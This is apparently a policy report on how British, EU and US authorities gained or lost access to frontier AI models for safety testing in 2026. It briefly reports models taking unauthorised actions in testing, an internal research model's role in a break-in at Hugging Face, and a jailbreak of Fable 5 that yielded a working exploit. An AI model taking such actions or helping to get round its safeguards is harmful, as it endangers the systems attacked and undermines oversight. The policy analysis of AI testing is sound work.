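| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No, according to the Financial Times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes, according to the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Probably not, judging by Kelly's report |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | By mid-November | Unclear |

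### How much voluntary access is worth

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the Mythos 5.1 report "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a network of foreign institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He concluded that any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious".

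The October reversal counts against the strong form of that prediction but supports part of the argument. AISI lost and regained its access through White House decisions, and its work as an evaluator seems to have made little difference either time. Good work had persuaded Anthropic to share Mythos Preview, but it could not protect AISI's access from the White House, which has more power over Anthropic than Britain does.

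Voluntary access can also make an institute careful about what it publishes, because a developer it embarrasses may not give it the next model. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. So far there is little sign that AISI has held back, though outsiders can't easily tell when an institute has softened a report. AISI published findings of unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol only weeks before Anthropic left it out. No one has shown that Anthropic's decision was connected to those findings, and the White House's request is enough to explain it.

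If the American companies stopped cooperating, AISI could still test open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If AISI could test only open-weight models, it would learn what a given level of ability looks like perhaps half a year after the leading companies reached it. That would still help with long-term planning, but it would be far too late for a bank deciding what to patch this month.

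### Should Britain make testing compulsory?

For a long time the government said AISI didn't need statutory powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get them, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave much the same answer in October 2025, when asked in the Lords about binding regulatory functions for the institute. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* records both exchanges. Under this approach, a regulator that already oversees hospitals would also oversee a diagnostic tool used in one. That makes sense for a diagnostic tool, but it works less well for a model's hacking ability, because no regulator oversees a criminal who uses the model to break into the hospital's systems.

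Narayan's defence of the voluntary system in July 2026 was more practical. He argued that it worked because AISI was already getting the models that mattered from all three leading companies. He did not rule out legislation later, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). His defence was reasonable at the time, but within two months AISI no longer had that access from all three companies.

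Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, drew the opposite lesson from Mythos 5.1, writing that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. Brundage called the episode a "worrying precedent" for safety in general, since the better-resourced of the two institutes did not get the model.

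The case for a duty is stronger if it would have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1, which depends on how Parliament wrote it. A duty covering models on sale in Britain would have missed Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to US organisations. A duty covering the underlying model could have reached it through Fable 5.1. Anthropic could then have cited British law as a respectable reason to turn down the US government's request. But the White House could have replaced the request with an order, as it did in June. Anthropic might then have had to choose between breaking one country's law and keeping Fable 5.1 out of Britain, and it would presumably have kept the model out. A British duty would therefore be more useful against a reluctant company than against a determined US government.

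AISI might also lose some of what it gets now if the law compelled companies to cooperate. Anthropic gave it unfinished models, unpublished configurations and internal security information, and it would be hard to list all of that in a statute in advance. A company under a legal duty might hand over only what the law requires. But Britain could set a legal minimum and keep the voluntary arrangements on top of it, so this is more an argument for a modest duty than for none.

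Parliament would also have to decide whether a company must submit the model alone or the model working as an agent with internet access, passwords and permission to run programs. The July incidents happened in the second setting, with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off.

Ministers' language changed much during the autumn. In a speech planned for 12 October, a day after the Telegraph reported the reversal, Narayan was to warn that the leading laboratories could not be left to regulate themselves. On 29 November AISI's directors wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed the uncertainty. They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns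 AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day and set out four principles, including independent verification. He said experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. One of the MPs, Liam Byrne, objected that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report, and asked whether the companies would go along with such principles. Burnham replied that people in the laboratories were worried about the pace and had called for intervention, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

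At the end of November 2026, British law still did not require companies to submit AI models for testing. In his announcement that day, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they remain free to decline. The bill before Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, deals with the organisations that attackers target. It toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government also plans an amendment that would commit it to reviewing whether the rules should cover its own services.

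Burnham wants to address the models themselves through an international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. The US would have to sign too, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements on developers. According to The Straits Times, though, his position seemed to be shifting by October.

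## The EU AI Office's powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to a frontier model, and the European Commission can fine a company that refuses. Lawyers disagree about whether the law covered Mythos Preview. The office also has less testing experience than Britain's AISI, though no British law obliges a company to give AISI's experienced testers a model.

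### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act sorts models by the amount of computing used to train them, counted in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones and puts it in a stricter category, the general-purpose model with systemic risk. A single Nvidia A100 chip at its rated top speed would need about a thousand years to do 10²⁵ operations.

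The Commission can also place a model that falls below the threshold in this category, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS sees little doubt that Mythos Preview belongs in the category, and points out that the act's preamble names offensive hacking abilities as a systemic risk.

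A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve computing power well in advance, the Commission expects them to make an estimate before the main training run begins. The Commission can therefore learn about a model long before it is finished. But the company only has to give the estimated number of operations, which may be off by 30 per cent, and explain its method. The AI Office cannot learn from this how well the model can hack.

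A company that wants to keep its model out of the category has to send more information, including actual or forecast test results. It cannot argue that good safeguards make the model safe enough to leave out, because the Commission treats safeguards only as a way of meeting the duties.

### Where the power to inspect lies

Article 92 of the act grants the power to inspect models, though some press reports attribute it to Article 55. Article 55 sets out the duties of developers of systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains these duties, which appear in the first row below.

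| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 55 | Developers must test their models, including by attacking them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware |
| 91 | The Commission can request documents and information |
| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can demand access to it |
| 93 | The Commission can require a company to comply with the act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
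| 101 | The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office can open an evaluation on either of two grounds, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 92*. It can check whether a company is complying with the act, but only if the documents it obtained under Article 91 are not enough. It can also investigate systemic risks in the EU, "in particular" after a formal alert from the scientific panel. The office does not have to request documents first on the second ground, and the words "in particular" suggest it need not wait for an alert either. That would make the second ground the faster route for a model like Mythos. In both cases the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

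Article 92 mentions access to source code and access through APIs, which let software send requests to a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, is much more specific. The Commission may ask for the model's weights (its trained parameters), access to the machines that host it, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can set minimum speeds so that the company cannot provide a connection too slow for testing. It can also make the company switch off logging of the testers' activity.

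On paper, this is more than AISI can count on. Employee-level access would presumably include versions of a model without its public safeguards, so a tester who asked Fable 5 hacking questions would get answers from Fable 5 itself rather than from Opus 4.8.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, companies that withhold information or access can be fined up to 3 per cent of turnover. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for these refusals, but the Commission's text contains no lower tier. With a lower maximum, a company might find it cheaper to refuse a test than to fail one. Christoph estimates that 3 per cent of turnover would come to more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

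However, fines take time because the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings, and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks apart, so the Commission could easily fine a company over a model it had already replaced.

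In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. These measures require a risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence that the company has broken the act. A model's dangerous abilities would not be enough to justify them if the company had complied with the act.

This is the nearest thing the EU has to a veto before release. Article 92 does not require evaluation before release, and companies do not need the AI Office's approval to launch a model, although The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can demand to evaluate models "before regional release". Farrell wants a future revision of the act to add such a requirement, and points out that EU law already requires checks before sale for AI systems in high-risk uses such as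 recruitment.

### What changed on 2 August 2026

The duties on developers have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission's power to enforce them began. During that year, the Commission could classify models, but it could not demand access or impose fines. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

The AI Office therefore had no power to compel Anthropic to do anything when Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, even if the act covered the model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, replied to a member of the European Parliament that from August "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory" (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

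In 2026 the EU passed an "AI Omnibus", which postponed the act's main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the omnibus did not change the August powers over general-purpose models. The firm also reports that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it questions a company informally, and to use its formal powers if those fail. The EU's first information requests followed the 2026 security incidents at AI companies.

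The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives some idea of how quickly the AI Office is likely to enforce its rules. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law taking effect for the largest platforms, but that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office has fewer staff than the team that handled those cases, and enforcement may now carry more political risk for the EU. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under the EU's competition rules for digital markets.

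### What companies tell the office before release

The Code of Practice turns the general duties in Article 55 into specific commitments. Its chapter on safety and security requires a signatory to write a Model Report on each systemic-risk model, covering the risks the company found and its reasons for going ahead with the model. The company must also describe how it has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models, and how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*).

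The company has to give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. It may send the full version up to 15 business days late if it is acting in good faith and provides an interim report. The early notification leaves out the model's abilities, so the office may not receive a detailed account of the model until launch day, which may be too late to influence the launch. The Commission encourages an informal dialogue during training, which could give the office this information earlier, but companies do not have to take part.

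A signatory may also black out parts of the report if its own country's national security laws require it. This exception looks more important now than it may have in 2025, because the White House has since told American companies which foreign governments may see their models.

Companies that sign the Code also agree to develop, release or use a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. They make this judgement using criteria they write themselves, and the AI Office can challenge it afterwards.

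Outside evaluators provide a partial check. Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified, independent evaluators test the model. It can skip this step if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Any reports from the evaluators go into the Model Report, so the AI Office could read independent results without running a test itself.

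The weakness is that the company chooses the evaluator. The second exception could also cover many cases while qualified evaluators are few. The Commission admits in its guidelines that outside evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. It plans to take this into account when it enforces the rules.

A company that does not sign the Code has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, and can expect more requests for information and access. Meta is the best-known American developer that has not signed.

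### Does the act cover a model withheld from Europe?

The act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge.

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, interprets the act narrowly, as regulating only models placed on the EU market. That reading leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not sell in Europe.

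Even on the narrow view, Anthropic arguably supplied Mythos in the EU if it let engineers in Dublin send requests to the model, although it had announced no European launch. Glasswing's partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, which have engineers in Europe. The Commission accepts that a developer can keep a model out of the EU by excluding its distribution and use there "in a clear and unequivocal way". If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, that company takes on the developer's duties. Whether Anthropic has those duties for Mythos may therefore depend on the wording of its contracts with its partners.

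#### Internal use

The Commission's guideline on internal use could bring Mythos Preview back under the AI Act if Anthropic's own use of the model was essential to a service it provides to others. If its staff relied on the model before the launch to write and secure the software behind Claude, which European customers pay for, the Commission could call that use essential. Anthropic could reply that Claude had run well before Mythos existed. That seems a good answer for the first few weeks, but it would get weaker as the company handed more of its engineering to the model. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the act.

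Pistillo argues more broadly that the act can apply to a model that its developer uses internally in the EU. The act also covers companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, which includes supplying a system for their own use. An AI system here means a working product built around a model, such as a coding agent with tools and passwords. According to the act's preamble, a company that builds its own model into such a system has also placed the model on the market. The act would therefore apply to Mythos if Anthropic gave its European staff a coding agent that ran on it.

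Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) makes the same case, and adds that most internal uses require companies to build a model into a system. If so, few models in serious use would fall outside the Act. This reading would also bring EU law closer to California's 2025 law on frontier models, which explicitly covers the risks of internal use.

This argument is open to a textual objection. The article that defines the act's scope uses "putting into service" only for AI systems. For general-purpose models, it mentions only "placing on the market". Lawmakers who wanted to cover models that a company keeps for itself could easily have written both phrases. Pistillo's answer relies on the preamble, which can help a court interpret an article but cannot create a duty that the articles leave out. The argument also requires some use in the EU, so it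 would fail if Anthropic had limited the agent to its American offices.

The act also covers an AI system if people use its output in the EU. CMS finds it unclear whether the act would apply if somebody used a model that is blocked in Europe to hack European computers. Slaughter and May, another law firm, calls the boundary between intended and incidental use in the EU uncertain, and warns that companies abroad could face an open-ended risk. The rule on output would be of limited help to the AI Office because it covers AI systems, while the duties in Article 55 apply to models.

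#### The research exemptions

Two exemptions could still remove a model from the act's scope. One, in Article 2(6), covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Apollo Research reads it narrowly, because the act treats research aimed at a product differently. Under that reading, models built to study how neural networks work would qualify, but Mythos Preview would not, because Anthropic gave it to companies to secure their commercial software.

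The other exemption, in Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. CMS thinks Anthropic could probably rely on it. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. CMS suggests that Glasswing probably was not such a test, but this is debatable. Glasswing's members used Mythos to search for flaws in operating systems and browsers that millions of people were running, which looks more like ordinary use than testing a prototype. The exemption also ends once the company places the model on the market, so it does not determine when that happened.

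#### The same model under two names

For Anthropic's later models, the Commission has a simpler argument. Its guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large training run as a single model, from the start of that run until the model goes out of use. On this view, if Anthropic sells Fable 5 in Europe, it has also placed the model underlying Mythos 5 on the EU market and must assess the risks of both versions. The same reasoning applies to Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1.

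The Commission could use this argument to demand access to a Mythos model that Anthropic offered only to American organisations. Anthropic would struggle to argue that removing safeguards made the restricted version a different model, because the Commission looks at the training run and Anthropic itself describes the two versions as the same model.

Mythos Preview had no public counterpart in April. The arguments from internal use and from the partners' European staff might together have been enough to cover it, but Anthropic would have had a reasonable defence. CMS noted that the Commission could have designated it as a systemic-risk model anyway, but doubted that this would be productive and expected the EU to be cautious.

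The question still matters for models that a company never releases. OpenAI found that a research model it used only internally had "the broadest confirmed role" in a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites the finding and warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the act. Because such a model has no public version, the AI Office would have to rely on the disputed arguments about internal use.

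### How many people enforce this

Virkkunen gave the official staff figures in June 2026, after Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules. The AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

Some reports give a smaller figure, an enforcement team of 36. The three numbers do not necessarily conflict. The 140 covers the whole office, including the safety unit and staff who work on innovation and other parts of the act. The 36 may be an earlier count of the safety unit, or of only its enforcement staff. The relevant number for judging frontier models is the safety unit's staff of about 40, though not all of them would be testers.

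Others have proposed much larger teams. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the office's safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people between them. Farrell's think tank, Pour Demain, recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. AISI already had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, and unlike the AI Office, it does not have to enforce a law.

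Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes why the office has grown slowly. In autumn 2025 it had just over 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. Virkkunen's figure suggests it still had fewer than that the following June.

The AI Office struggles to hire technical staff partly because of pay. Recent job adverts offered between $55,000 and $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. That is good pay for most jobs in Europe, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. The office must also hire EU citizens, and it is under informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. Applications to the AI Office take months, and some candidates have accepted other offers while waiting. At least two people left the office for AISI during 2025.

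The terms of employment also make recruitment harder. Farrell explains that the office's technology specialists have contracts that come up for renewal every year and can last six years at most. A senior engineer would have to give up a much higher salary for a job with no long-term future.

The office was also slow to appoint a lead scientific adviser, who helps test and evaluate models. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in April 2026, when Mythos Preview came out. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, now has the job.

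### Outside help

The law lets the office make up for its small staff by appointing independent experts to evaluate models. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel without a separate call for applications, and it can also draw up a standing list of other experts. The panel has 60 members and first met shortly before enforcement began. But it is an advisory body of individual scientists and lacks the software and test networks that a laboratory would have.

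Contractors could supply those. Farrell mentions a €9 million tender for outside organisations to evaluate models. That could pay for a useful set of tests, but AISI started with £100 million. Transformer puts the AI Office's own funding at €46.5 million, less than half of AISI's starting budget.

Finding experts who are both experienced and independent may be harder than paying them. When the Commission appoints an evaluator, it must consider any contracts the evaluator has had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, since evaluators might go easy on a company that has paid them. But evaluators often learn to test frontier models by working for the companies that make them, because those companies control access to the models. The Commission can still appoint such people if it judges their ties acceptable, and the company being evaluated may object to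 its choice.

### Could the office run an evaluation itself?

The AI Office could probably run a narrow assessment of a frontier model with its few dozen technical staff. With employee-level access, a small team could repeat some of a developer's own tests to check the published results. It could also try to break the safeguards of the version sold in Europe. For either task, the office would have better legal access than almost any other public tester.

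The AI Office is much less likely to be able to measure by itself how well a new model attacks a defended network. It would need test networks comparable to AISI's and staff who could run them, and the same unit would also have to read Model Reports and handle incidents at several companies. ENISA, to which Anthropic offered Mythos in June, can help with cybersecurity but not with risks such as biological weapons or loss of human control.

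The office would therefore depend on contractors for a full evaluation, while choosing the questions and checking the answers itself. That can work if it keeps enough technical staff to notice badly designed tests. It would also have to complete several formal steps in the first few weeks, such as consulting the AI Board, adopting a decision setting out the access it needs and appointing the experts. If it began these steps only after a model's launch, the company might well have replaced the model by the time the results were ready.

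## The US order of June 2026 that cut off foreign users

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department took about a day to cut off all foreign users from two AI models, and in practice all American users lost access too. The European Commission, by contrast, has to complete several formal steps before it can test a model.

The episode began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 just after its launch on 9 June and found a jailbreak. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from Anthropic's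 competitors.

The next day, a Friday, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time. By 10 pm Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### What the letter required

According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence from his department before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not formally ban the models.

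The order also applied inside the US because the "deemed exports" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export. A French engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco offices would have needed a licence to use Fable 5.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once. Checking everyone who logged in would not have been enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that customers build models into their own software, so a foreign employee may use one without opening an account with Anthropic.

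Officials may have wanted the complete shutdown. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites reports that officials were trying to make Anthropic withdraw the models while the government assessed them, and were not specifically targeting Britain and Europe.

### A new use of export law

The government did not publish the letter, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

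The department has often used private letters like this one to stop American firms from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, since it covered all foreigners everywhere.

It is also doubtful that using Fable 5 from abroad counts as an export. A customer in Lyon sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, but the model stays on the servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

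Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. On 18 June, members of Congress questioned the order in a letter to the Commerce Department (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). These objections could not help foreign users quickly. Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, although it thought the government had misunderstood the facts, and a court would have needed much longer to decide.

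### Which of the government's reasons are confirmed

The government's stated reason was the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which draws on a copy of the letter. Bloomberg, which also had a copy, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick could name the risk, as the regulation requires, without giving evidence for it.

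Both sides agree that the jailbreak triggered the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote publicly that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). But a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us* (2026)).

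The two sides also disagree about how serious the flaw was. Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested eight other models, and all of them could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it is specific enough for others to check. The government has published nothing comparable to support its view.

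A third reason is less certain. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, describe it as a South Korean telecommunications company. According to the same report, the government had approved a list of 111 new recipients, Anthropic then added about 50 more, and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when asked. Some reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link with China.

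This reason matters more to other governments than the jailbreak does. Anthropic could fix a flaw in its safeguards within two weeks, but a foreign organisation may be unable to answer a suspicion about its ties if it cannot see the evidence.

Some commentators saw the order as revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks and a White House official denied this, though Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, said on X that events were proving him right to have dropped Anthropic. Two weeks later OpenAI also had to limit its GPT-5.6 launch, which suggests that the dispute was at most part of the explanation.

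### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them large companies and government agencies. Their foreign employees could also use the model, as could Anthropic's. Germany's cybersecurity agency therefore had no access to Mythos 5, even though a German engineer at an approved American company could use it.

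Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, although it was the version with stronger safeguards. Wingrove and Metz took this as a sign that officials were still wary of making the underlying technology widely available (*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026).

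Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. DW reports that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. However, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded the government.

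| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic's customers generally | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company |
| 26 June | Nobody outside the company | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic's customers worldwide | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

As the last row shows, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a European agency, but it was still "coordinating" with the US government over which international partners could have it. A foreign agency therefore still depended on US agreement, and it no longer had a formal order to challenge.

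### What foreign authorities lost

A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the UK's AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This does not establish what access the institute still had that day.

AISI probably lost access to both models on 12 June. Anthropic announced it was removing access for all users, and nobody has reported an exception for the institute. The 26 June list consisted of US institutions. AISI was testing Mythos 5 again in July, so the gap seems to have lasted a few weeks at most. It still had its earlier results, but meanwhile it could not check whether Amazon's technique worked as described or whether Anthropic's new classifier stopped it.

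Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had promised ENISA a place in Glasswing less than two weeks before the order. ENISA lost that place and did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September.

Organisations that already had the older Mythos Preview probably kept it. About 200 firms, some of them outside the US, had access to Mythos through Glasswing in early June. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that access to all its other models would continue. It did not name Mythos Preview, and Mayer Brown describes the order more loosely as covering Anthropic's "Mythos and Fable models". But accounts based on copies of the letter refer only to the newest models.

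If that is right, some reports exaggerate the damage to defenders abroad. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes allied governments losing a model that many were already using to find weaknesses in critical systems. Those governments must have done most of that work with Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 had been out for only three days.

Claims about ordinary users need the same caution. The Next Web reports that British hospitals and financial firms had built Fable 5 into their work and suddenly lost it. A few may have done so, but Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, more convincingly calls the disruption minimal, since few organisations could have come to depend on a product in three days. The disruption would have been much worse if the order had come after a year of use.

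European banks had little access to lose. Reuters reported on 16 June that none had yet received Mythos. If that included British banks, Anthropic had not kept its April promise to supply them within a week.

### Britain asks for an exemption

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had his officials lobby the White House over the weekend after the order to restore British access, and he planned to raise it with President Trump at the G7 summit. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph that Britain would not get special treatment. City AM reported that US officials expected any relaxation to apply to all countries at once, as happened on 30 June.

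Britain had more reason than most countries to expect an exemption, because it belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the US and its institute had just helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. Key concludes that there is "no exception for best friends". This may be slightly unfair if the real US aim was to take the models off the market everywhere, since exempting Britain would have defeated that aim. It was still a bad sign for Britain that it did not get even a narrow exemption for testing, despite its institute's work.

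Some British officials had expected this kind of restriction. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, predicted in a 2019 doctoral thesis that states would use tools such as export controls to restrict AI companies for national security reasons.

Other governments drew similar lessons. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but "we will have done something wrong" by failing to diversify (Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026)). In Singapore, an MP asked the government how far behind the frontier the country could safely be. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied that access to frontier models helps with specific uses such as advanced research.

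### The "trusted partners" talks at Evian

G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, several delegates asked US officials, mainly Lutnick, about a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to three diplomatic sources in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The sources did not say which delegation had raised the idea first. One said the partners could be countries or companies.

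A scheme for companies might give a European bank's security team access while the bank's supervisor still had no way to test the model. A scheme for countries could cover a public institute like AISI, but each government would have to be responsible for everyone it gave access to.

The leaders' joint statement created neither kind of scheme. Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that the leaders promised closer coordination on frontier AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. These experts would have no new right to test the models.

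French President Emmanuel Macron expected progress on access within weeks. He argued that wider access was in America's own interest, because nobody would buy US AI that could be shut off at any moment. Fable 5's return two weeks later removed much of the pressure for an agreement.

The scheme probably still did not exist in December 2026. If it had been working, Britain would not have had to lobby again in the autumn to win back AISI's early access to new models.

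### What the US government gets

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the US government preview their most capable models for 30 days. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel of the London defence think tank RUSI, explains that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers, and that the government sees them before any other "trusted partner". In September the White House applied the same sequence to AISI. Hurel asks whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether that was just the period the two sides could agree on.

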